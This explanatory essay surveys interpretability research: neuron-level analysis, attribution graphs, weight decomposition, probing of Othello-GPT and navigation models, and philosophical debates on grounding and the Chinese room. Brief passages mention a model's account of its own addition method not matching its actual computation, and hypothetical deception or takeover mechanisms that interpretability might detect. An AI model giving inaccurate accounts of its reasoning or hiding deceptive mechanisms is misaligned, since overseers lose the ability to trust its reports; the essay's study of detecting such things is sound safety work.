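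Average agreement fell from 0.27 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The drop is small, but it occurred in all 12 pairs of models. Agreement with brain scans of people reading the same sentences also fell, by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. The best rotation the researchers found did much better than the original units, so they call the units "partially canonical". These results support Cammarata's view that units are not arbitrary, but count against treating them as the natural parts of everything a model does. They don't test his claim directly, because de Varda and colleagues examined the numbers that layers pass to each other, while he examined neurons inside the layers.

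### Goodfire's follow-up tests

On 10 November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to the essay, with Cammarata among its authors. The paper studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and examines what neurons do in the model as well as which texts activate them.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. For example, a model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and a 2.9% rise in loss would lower this to 12.8%. This result partly answers the worry about thresholds, because ignoring weak activations is more defensible if removing them barely affects the model's predictions on ordinary text.

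The team then sorted each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons cause them and which later ones use them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team concedes that some are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Given that description and a passage, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the passage was one the neuron would respond to or random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" separates passages about Denver from random ones even if the neuron responds to the whole American West.

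In a second, more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because a wrong description would not restore the model's predictions. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

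Neurons rarely act alone, however. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on 10 million prompts, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and linked neurons that were often among the most influential together. They then used a standard method to find clusters of linked neurons, which produced thousands of candidate groups.

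A group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. When the team removed the six, the probability of the model's most likely next word changed by 42 percentage points on average. When the team kept the six and removed nearly all of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers, leaving four that are active on a large share of all prompts, it changed by only 8 points.

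The six neurons all contribute to predicting "an", some more than others. Removing any one of them hardly matters, but removing several does. A team that tested neurons one at a time might therefore have concluded that none of them was involved. Other groups are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruins the prediction.

Shilov and colleagues applied the same tests to another 10 million prompts. A group of neurons passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if removing the other neurons in the same layers while keeping the group largely preserved the prediction. On 10.3% of the prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons passed for at least one layer. Random groups passed on 3%. When a group had to pass the tests for at least 12 layers at once, the share fell to 3.3%.

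These numbers are lower than the 90%, and a group that passes explains only what some layers contribute to one prediction. Most of the groups also do simple things. Of those the team classified, 42.3% dealt with common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% looked up or calculated something. But the method examined only the last token of each prompt and could assign a neuron to only one group in each clustering, so it will have missed some mechanisms, and a better method might raise the 10.3% figure.

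Researchers at Goodfire, whose business is interpretability, produced the essay and both follow-ups. Others can repeat their tests, which matters more than who ran them first, but outside replication would make the results considerably more secure.

### Tracing a whole computation

Knowing what the parts respond to is not enough to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this path with attribution graphs, diagrams of the features active on one prompt and how they influence each other.

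The graphs come from a stand-in for the model. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, that learns to predict what the neurons in each layer will contribute to that layer and all later ones. The researchers replace the neurons with its features, add a correction for its errors on the prompt, and calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the others. They then remove the weak links so that a person can read the graph.

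In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the team replaced them in the original model with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model went through the intermediate step and had not just memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

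The graph for 36 + 59 showed Claude 3.5 Haiku using two routes at once. One estimated the sum, and the other computed only its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the only possible sum ending in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The explanation was correct by school standards, but it did not describe what the graph showed. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever method made its predictions accurate. A model's account of its own method therefore needs to be checked against its activations, as Tigges and colleagues checked their neuron descriptions.

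Shilov and colleagues cite a study that found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that help with addition and with questions about hours, weekdays and months. These neurons track patterns that repeat at different intervals, as the angles in the modular addition network do.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought a graph captured only a small part of what the model had done. This figure is not comparable with the 10.3% for Llama, because Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, while Shilov and colleagues ran automatic tests on a large sample.

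The method's weak point is the stand-in, which does not always match the original model. When the Anthropic team ran the stand-in for a smaller model without corrections, it chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. A graph may therefore show how the transcoder gets an answer rather than how the model does. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* confirmed that transcoders can find interesting structure with little guidance, but also reported hints that they break a computation into different steps from those the original model uses.

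### Taking the weights themselves apart

Neurons and features describe activations, which change with every input. The weights stay the same, so a description of them would cover every input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to split the weights of a small language model into pieces that each do one thing.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose first output is 3 times the first input plus the second, and whose second output is the first input plus 3 times the second. Its grid of weights is the sum of two simpler grids:

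| | Weights for output 1 | Weights for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Piece A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Piece B | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Piece A responds to the sum of the inputs and piece B to their difference. For the inputs 1 and 1, piece A gives 4 and 4, which is the layer's whole output, and piece B gives nothing. For 1 and −1, the whole output comes from piece B. Each piece has a clear role, but no single weight in the layer belongs to only one of them. The 3, for example, comes partly from A and partly from B.

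A grid of weights can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues train their pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for each input. It must be possible to remove the other pieces without harming the output. Removing them all at once is not a strict enough test, because two pieces might contribute 5 and −5 to the same total. Removing both would change nothing, but removing only one would make the output wrong. During training, the method therefore searches for the most damaging combination of removals among the supposedly unneeded pieces, and adjusts the pieces until even that combination does little harm.

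The resulting pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features. Some handled closing brackets or choosing between "his" and "her", and those in the attention layers often spanned several units that engineers had designed to be separate. As a proof of concept, the team also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. Changing the weights and getting the expected effect is a demanding test of an explanation, and such changes are hard to plan with activation-based methods.

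However, the model had four layers and 67 million weights. Kimi K3 has over 40,000 times as many weights, and nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

In their work on sparse circuits, OpenAI researchers instead try to make the network readable from the start. During training, they force most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In one of these models, a handful of units store whether a quotation opened with a single or a double mark and close it with the same kind. Such models are less capable than ordinary ones that use the same amount of compute.

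In November 2026, thezvi reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can directly and usefully edit the weights of language models. Such an edit would be evidence of understanding if the editor, human or machine, had predicted which behaviour would change and which would not, and tests had confirmed both predictions. A useful edit is not enough to show understanding, because gradient descent makes useful changes to weights at every step of training without producing an explanation of them.

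### Labels, predictions and guarantees

Researchers can label a neuron well and still be unable to predict the model's answers. A label such as "mentions of the *Titanic*" describes when the neuron responds, but the model's answer also depends on how thousands of other neurons use its output. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues report concerns damage from removing one neuron at a time while the rest of the model runs as usual. Predicting an answer from descriptions alone would require replacing all the neurons with their descriptions at once, and small errors could build up from layer to layer.

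Ruling out a behaviour is harder still, because it requires a claim about every input. Nanda objects to the October essay partly because he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, as Hindustan Times describes it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs and far more groups of three or more. A quick general method for ruling out behaviours is unlikely, since even determining whether a given neuron can ever turn on is intractable in the worst case.

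The unexplained remainder matters more here than it does for labelling. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of poles in Qwen3-32B are not understood. The same share of Llama-3.1-8B would be roughly 18,000 to 37,000 poles, and even a few neurons can matter, since six were enough to control the choice of word after "an". Average loss can also miss serious errors. If removing the weak activations ruined a model's prediction on one token in a million, raising its loss there by 10, the average would rise by 0.00001. That is far too little to notice, but that token might determine whether an agent deletes a file.

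Cammarata responds to the problem of scale by arguing that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing. He also expects a broad idea such as deception to consist of many narrower mechanisms, which people can find only by mapping the whole network. He calls the most hopeful version of this "highly speculative". It would be more convincing if someone had already used a partial map to predict an unwanted behaviour that ordinary testing had missed.

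Partial knowledge of a model can still reveal faults. One confirmed mechanism for deceiving users would show that the model has a problem, even if the rest of it remained unread. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no faults, unless the researchers can show how often the same search finds faults planted on purpose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded before the dispute, Nanda argued for using several methods that each add some confidence in a system's safety, including probes, which he called "really simple, really boring" and said actually work.

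## Whether a network's internal states represent the world

A probe can detect harmful requests from a network's activations even if the network does not use the pattern the probe picks up. The probe's success shows that activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, but not that the network represents harm. Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", but philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for a state that stands for something and helps explain what a system does.

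### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the philosophers' sense of "representation" into tests for language models. Under these tests, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular, if it meets three conditions. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible in principle for the pattern to misrepresent the property.

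Many things meet the first condition without representing anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire. But nobody thinks a cloud from a smoke machine is mistaken. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast does give a false alarm, because its purpose is to signal fires.

Harding measures information by how much the activations reduce uncertainty. If a noun is equally likely to be singular or plural, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the activations always make one answer 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry 0.53 bits. A probe's expected error, measured in the same units, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A low error therefore proves that the activations carry the information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

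A powerful probe can also learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label and trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's activations. The model could not have learned these made-up labels, so a probe that got them right must have memorised them. A probe with a hidden layer did nearly as well on the random labels as on real parts of speech. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was about as accurate on parts of speech but much worse on the random labels, so its success is better evidence of what the model represents. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents software for such checks, warns that the pitfalls of probing can lead to premature or incorrect claims.

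To test whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations. Suppose BERT, a model that fills in missing words, has to complete "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Researchers suspect that it tracks which nouns are singular. They erase that information, and the model now gives both verbs the same probability. The model may have been using the erased information, but the edit could also have caused the change by scrambling information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires an edit to remove information about one property and leave the rest intact, though she accepts that real experiments can only approximate this.

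Her test for error works in the other direction. Suppose the model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a probe indicates that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If researchers push the activations towards "noun" and change nothing else, and the model then accepts the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word.

Some researchers consider the third condition, the possibility of error, unnecessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a list of criteria can leave error out. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the explanations less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the condition redundant for beliefs but adds other requirements, including coherence. The possibility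 of error is still worth testing because it distinguishes a state that represents something from one that merely correlates with it, as smoke does with fire.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known test case is a network that plays Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip. If a row is black, white, white, empty, Black may play on the empty square and flip the two white discs. If the row is black, white, black, empty, playing there would trap no white discs in that row. To know which moves are legal, a player must know the current colour of every disc, which may have flipped many times since it was placed.

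In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no board, rules or colours and no indication that the symbols for C4 and B4 were related. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The team also trained a version without any game that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised lists of moves.

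They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of about 47%. The table gives each probe's error rate in the layer where it did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

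The untrained network serves as a control. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, which is why probes beat the constant guess. But the stronger probe could not reconstruct the board from that information, so the probe's own computation does not explain the drop from 25.4% to 1.7%.

To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They let the network continue and compared its highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Its predictions from before the edits averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average after editing was 0.06. The network had never received a list of moves leading to such a board,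 so it could not have been recalling an answer.

The edit had to be repeated at successive layers, because later layers sometimes restored the disc's true colour from the list of moves. Once the edit held, the state misrepresented the game, and the network chose moves that would have been right for the edited board. This is good evidence for all three of Harding's conditions, though her test for error would start from a mistake the network made by itself. Nobody can show that the edits changed nothing else, but general damage is very unlikely to have produced the right moves for the edited board.

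### Mine and yours

The linear probes did badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels were the problem. When they used a linear probe to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

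The linear probe did poorly with the labels black and white because of the same problem that the single-layer perceptron could not solve. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. This is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, and no weighted sum can compute it. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and half of the other 47%, or about 76% in total, which is close to what the linear probe achieved with these labels.

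The network's encoding also suits its task, since the rule for legal moves is the same for both players when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". People see black and white discs, so the first team looked for colours. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

With a linear code, editing the board takes one addition per layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty"

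Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and removing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same code, with probe accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last few. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Llama 2. They concluded that all seven learned the board layout and had very similar features for it.

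But the board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the whole board could first be read correctly and at which layer the legal moves were already right. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Edits to the board still changed its late moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods.

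### A street map of Manhattan that could not exist

Shortcuts were a much bigger problem in networks that learned to give directions. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes between intersections in Manhattan. Almost every turn the transformers proposed was legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations with over 90% accuracy.

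The team then tested whether the turns were consistent with one another. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. If they lead to different intersections, some continuation should usually be valid for only one of them. The networks often failed these tests, although their individual turns were legal. The researchers drew the map that best fitted the proposed routes, and it contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles and some passing over other streets.

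This also affected how well the networks navigated. The researchers occasionally replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a road were closed. When they did this at about 1% of turns, a network trained on the shortest routes went from completing nearly all its trips to completing roughly two thirds.

Counting legal moves can hide such failures. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns, a player who picks columns at random hardly ever makes an illegal move, because a column is closed only when it is full. A high share of legal moves therefore doesn't show whether the player is keeping track of the game.

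Training data made a large difference. A network trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than the one trained on the shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues also found that the Othello network trained on random games did fairly well on their tests, while the one trained on championship games did not. Random games and walks include unusual situations that experts and efficient drivers avoid, so a network trained on them can't rely on patterns that hold only in common ones. In Othello, the amount of data may also explain part of the difference, because Li and colleagues had only about 112,000 championship games for training.

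### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their positions very accurately. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned this law, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of forces and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The formula did not resemble Newton's, and a different sample of solar systems gave a different formula.

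There are two ways to predict where a planet will go next. One uses the force. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration comes from Newton's law. The other way is to fit a curve to a long stretch of the path and continue it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The network had long paths to work with and a score for positions only, so nothing in its training required it to find the force. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that accurate prediction brings the underlying law with it. It is not evidence that the network failed to represent where the planets were.

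The same paper looked at Othello again, using networks whose training had rewarded legal moves. When these networks had to reconstruct boards, they sometimes got discs wrong but usually arrived at a board with the same legal moves as the correct one.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) examined how several language models, including Llama 3, do arithmetic. The researchers traced the answers to a small share of the neurons, most of which each follow a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of every number in that range. Another might favour numbers ending in 8. No single neuron works out the answer, but enough of them raise the probability of 158 to make it the model's answer. When the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied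 to a problem, accuracy fell much more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons.

They called this a "bag of heuristics", in contrast to a single general procedure. It resembles the two routes Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. It also helps explain why models have trouble with long numbers, since rules learned for short numbers may not cover long ones.

A model that relies on narrow rules can still have representations. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 carries information about the result that later layers use. It can also be wrong, for example if it responds when the result is 149. This makes it a reasonable candidate, by Harding's conditions, for a representation of the answer's approximate size. However, the models lack a single procedure that works for numbers of any size.

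*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) examined how Othello-GPT updates its internal representation of the board and found many local rules, each covering a few squares. One such rule changes particular discs when a player moves at A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Othello-GPT therefore supports both sides of the debate, since it has a representation of the board that researchers can read and edit but updates it using many special-case rules.

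### What "world model" commits someone to

The two bodies of evidence mostly address different questions. Harding's conditions apply to one property and one task. A network can meet them for the squares of a board or the size of a sum without having anything like a complete model of its subject. Vafa and colleagues require everything the network does in a domain to fit one consistent picture, which is closer to the coherence that *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* requires of beliefs. A network can meet Harding's conditions and still fail this test. The taxi network may have done so, but its probe results show only that it carried information about its location, since nobody edited that information to see whether the route would change.

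The disagreement is real when people use "world model" to predict how a network will behave. Someone who says that the taxi network has a map of Manhattan implies that it will find another route when a street is closed. It often didn't, so the claim was wrong as a prediction. The corresponding claim about Othello-GPT is much better supported, because the network found the right moves even on boards that no game can reach.

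Consistency is also a matter of degree. People's mental maps of their own cities are distorted, yet most people can get around a closed road. Errors alone therefore don't show that a network fails to represent a city. The stronger evidence against the taxi network is that its errors showed up after a handful of unexpected turns.

### Larger models

Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so researchers always know what a network's internal states should represent, but they usually don't know this for general language models. One approach is to use sentences so simple that their content is obvious. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs.

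If a model simply added up a list of numbers for each word, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would give the same total. Zhang and McCoy tested an older idea, the tensor product representation, which combines each word with its role before adding. Say "actor" is (1, 2), "chef" is (3, 1), the role of subject is (1, 1) and the role of object is (1, −1). To combine a word with a role, multiply every number in one by every number in the other:

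| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Actor as subject | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Chef as object | 3, 1 | −3, −1 |
| Sum | 4, 3 | −2, 1 |

Half of the first column plus half of the second gives the subject, (1, 2), which is the actor. Half of the first minus half of the second gives (3, 1), the chef. If the two people swap roles, the columns of the sum become (4, 3) and (2, −1), so the state encodes who sees whom.

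Zhang and McCoy fitted formulas of this kind to the activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B at the full stop. The formulas accounted for over 60% of the variation in each model, and over 90% in models designed to summarise sentences as lists of numbers. In small networks trained to copy or reverse strings of digits, Zhang and McCoy also replaced the network's real state with the one the formula produced. The networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time, which is direct evidence that they use the structure the formulas describe. In the large models, the formulas left a good deal of the variation unexplained, and every sentence had the same structure.

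This result and the experiment in which Claude answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California are hard to reconcile with the view that large models only track which words tend to occur together. But nobody has tested a large general model's representation of a whole domain as thoroughly as researchers have tested Othello-GPT. Zhang and McCoy's result also concerns only how the model represents a sentence. The model's state is the same whether or not any actor ever sees a chef, so the experiment does not show what connects that state to actors and chefs.

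### The dictionary without a way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could have their own meaning, rather than one that people read into them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that the learner doesn't know. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad added in a note that access to all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. A language model trained only on text is in much the same position as this learner.

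Stevan Harnad's argument was aimed at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, like the one in John Searle's Chinese room. He proposed neural networks as part of the remedy. A network that receives images of horses, along with corrections, can learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and this connects the word "horse" to horses. Only a basic vocabulary needs such direct connections to the world, because other words can be defined from it. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected, "zebra" can get its meaning from the description "a horse with stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

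Othello-GPT shows that a learner can get more from bare symbols than the dictionary example suggests. It started with 60 arbitrary symbols and learned how the squares they stand for are related. But a wall of lamps that switched between two colours by the rules of Othello would produce the same lists of moves, so nothing in the lists makes the network's states about discs rather than lamps.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière address the problem for neural networks in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They distinguish several things that people call grounding, such as links to perception and movement, and argue that the relevant one is reference, the connection between a state and the thing it is about. Drawing on existing theories of content, they hold that the state must carry information about the thing through a causal link, and that carrying this information must be the state's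 function, meaning that the system has the state because the information was useful in its past. Similarly, a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive.

Text can supply the causal link between a language model's internal states and the world. People write about rain partly because it rains, so patterns in their writing carry information about the weather. It is harder to show that the states have the function of carrying such information, because early training rewards the model for predicting words, whether or not they are true. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on people's preferences can give the states this function, since people prefer answers that are correct about the world. They also think that predicting text may be enough in limited domains, where the best way to predict the words is to track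 what they describe.

On this view, a network can represent the world without a body, but having a camera is not enough. Harnad himself wrote that the image in a camera doesn't mean the object it shows. A network could receive millions of pictures and still have no state whose function is to track what is in them.

Applied to Othello-GPT, the theory distinguishes the board from the lamps by the origin of the games. People played the championship games, but a program generated the random ones by sampling legal moves. No discs were involved in the random games, so the states of a network trained on them would at most be about positions in an abstract game. Two networks with similar activations could therefore represent different things because of their histories, and no probe could detect the difference.

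The weak point is what preference training rewards. A rater who wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon will prefer the answer that says so. If most raters share the mistake, training gives the model's states the function of tracking raters' beliefs about the wall, which only sometimes match the facts. Training would avoid this problem if the score depended on what happens in the world, such as whether a robot picks up a cup or drops it. Mollo and Millière can reply that people's beliefs about familiar things are mostly true, so a state that tracks those beliefs usually tracks the facts too. This reply is plausible for cups and rain, but much weaker for subjects in which raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

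## Whether learned representations amount to understanding

Some philosophers would deny that a network understands Othello even if its internal states represent the discs on a board. The best-known argument for this view comes from Searle (1980), who held in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the program performs.

### The Chinese room

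Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers conclude, without being told, that he did not eat it. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions from stored information about restaurants.

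Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he understands. His answers in the two languages are equally good, but he has no idea what the Chinese ones mean. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

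Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

- Programs are formal: they manipulate symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
- Minds have contents: a thought about an election is about the election.
- Manipulating symbols by shape is not by itself enough to produce contents.
- Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough to produce a mind.

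The story of the room is there to support the third premise, and most of the later dispute is about that premise.

Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose, since he denied only that a program could supply the power brains have to cause thoughts. He thought machines could think, because he counted people as machines, and he left open whether something made of other materials could think if it had that same power. He expected a simulation of thinking to fall short of thinking, just as a simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza.

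But some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a computer simulating a pocket calculator really adds. The pizza example cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like digestion or more like addition.

Searle also answered two early replies that matter for neural networks. One was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, which would connect its symbols to the world. Searle answered that he could still be the one in the room, handling the symbols without knowing that some came from the camera and others moved the arms. The other reply was to simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and concluded that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, and nor would the two together.

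### Symbols with and without inner structure

The programs Searle had in mind worked on symbols that stood for things. A LISP program, for example, might store the fact that Clyde is an elephant as (IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT). The symbol ELEPHANT itself contains no information about elephants. If a programmer replaced it everywhere with an unused label, the program would run as before.

In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a theory of the mind based on networks whose units and connections don't stand for anything by themselves. The meaning belongs to patterns across many units. According to Chalmers (1992) in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Smolensky held that intuitive thinking follows rules that apply to units and connections rather than to these patterns, and that it has no complete and exact description at the level of concepts. Researchers call such processing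 subsymbolic.

Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 1) for a dog, (2, 0) for an elephant and (1, −1) for a truck. The activations add up to 2 for both animals and 0 for the truck. The first minus the second is 0 for the dog and 2 for the elephant and the truck, which are both large. Neither neuron alone represents animals or size. Now suppose a later neuron, which computes only a weighted sum of these activations, has to output 1 for dogs, because they breathe, and 0 for trucks. Both weights must be 0.5, so it also outputs 1 for elephants, although it had no examples of them.

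If someone swapped a network's patterns for dog and truck, the network would make mistakes. Changing the weights to correct these would cause other mistakes, for example about mice, whose pattern is probably close to the dog's old one. Chalmers concludes that the dog pattern represents dogs partly because of its inner structure. On this view, Searle's objection that symbols have no meaning is true of single units, but nobody claimed that those had meanings.

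However, this example shows only that a pattern's relations to other patterns matter. Reordering a hidden layer's neurons along with their connections changes every pattern but not the network's behaviour. LISP symbols are also related to one another, through the facts and rules that contain them, and Chalmers considers this the most promising reply for defenders of the older programs. The two kinds of system therefore differ less sharply than they first appear to.

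Chalmers's defence also depends on how trained networks work. He puts networks in the same class as the older symbolic programs if their single units stand for concepts. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in a language model have one main function, such models are closer to symbolic programs than Smolensky's theory suggests.

Chalmers has another argument that does not depend on this. A brain follows the laws of physics, and each neuron fires or stays silent without regard to what anything means. Brains still have thoughts about things, so a system can follow meaningless rules at one level and have contents at a higher one. Searle had already accepted that brains carry out formal patterns, but he held that they produce thoughts because of their biochemistry, not the patterns. The brain is therefore not a clear counterexample to his premise, which is about what formal patterns can do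 by themselves. But it does show that meaningless steps are not evidence that the system as a whole lacks understanding.

### A magnet in a dark room

*Scientific American* printed Searle's 1990 article alongside a reply, *Could a Machine Think?*, by the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990). They tell a parallel story about James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In their story, a critic waves a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves cannot be light.

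The critic is wrong because the magnet moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. The Churchlands think the Chinese room is an equally poor guide to what symbol manipulation can produce. They also accuse Searle of assuming what he set out to prove, since his third premise is almost the same as his conclusion.

They nevertheless agreed with him that the room does not understand Chinese. Like him, they expected little from rule-based programs, but their reason was that such programs had done badly at tasks brains do quickly. They had more hope for networks modelled on the brain.

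Searle replied that the comparison with light fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, whereas a formal symbol only brings about the next step of the program. He added that he could decide the Chinese symbols stood for chess moves while someone looking through the window read them as stock market predictions, and nothing in the symbols would make one reading right.

A codebook made up afterwards can easily match one finished conversation to one game of chess, but it is much harder to find a reading that would also work for every other conversation the room could have. The more a system can do, the fewer readings fit. More than one may still remain, just as the lists of moves given to Othello-GPT fit coloured lamps as well as discs. Searle is therefore right that the symbols alone do not determine what they are about, but wrong to suggest that any reading will do.

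### The Chinese gym

Searle thought his argument also applied to neural networks. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, doing the work of a network's units and connections. Together they produce correct answers to questions in Chinese, although none of them understands Chinese.

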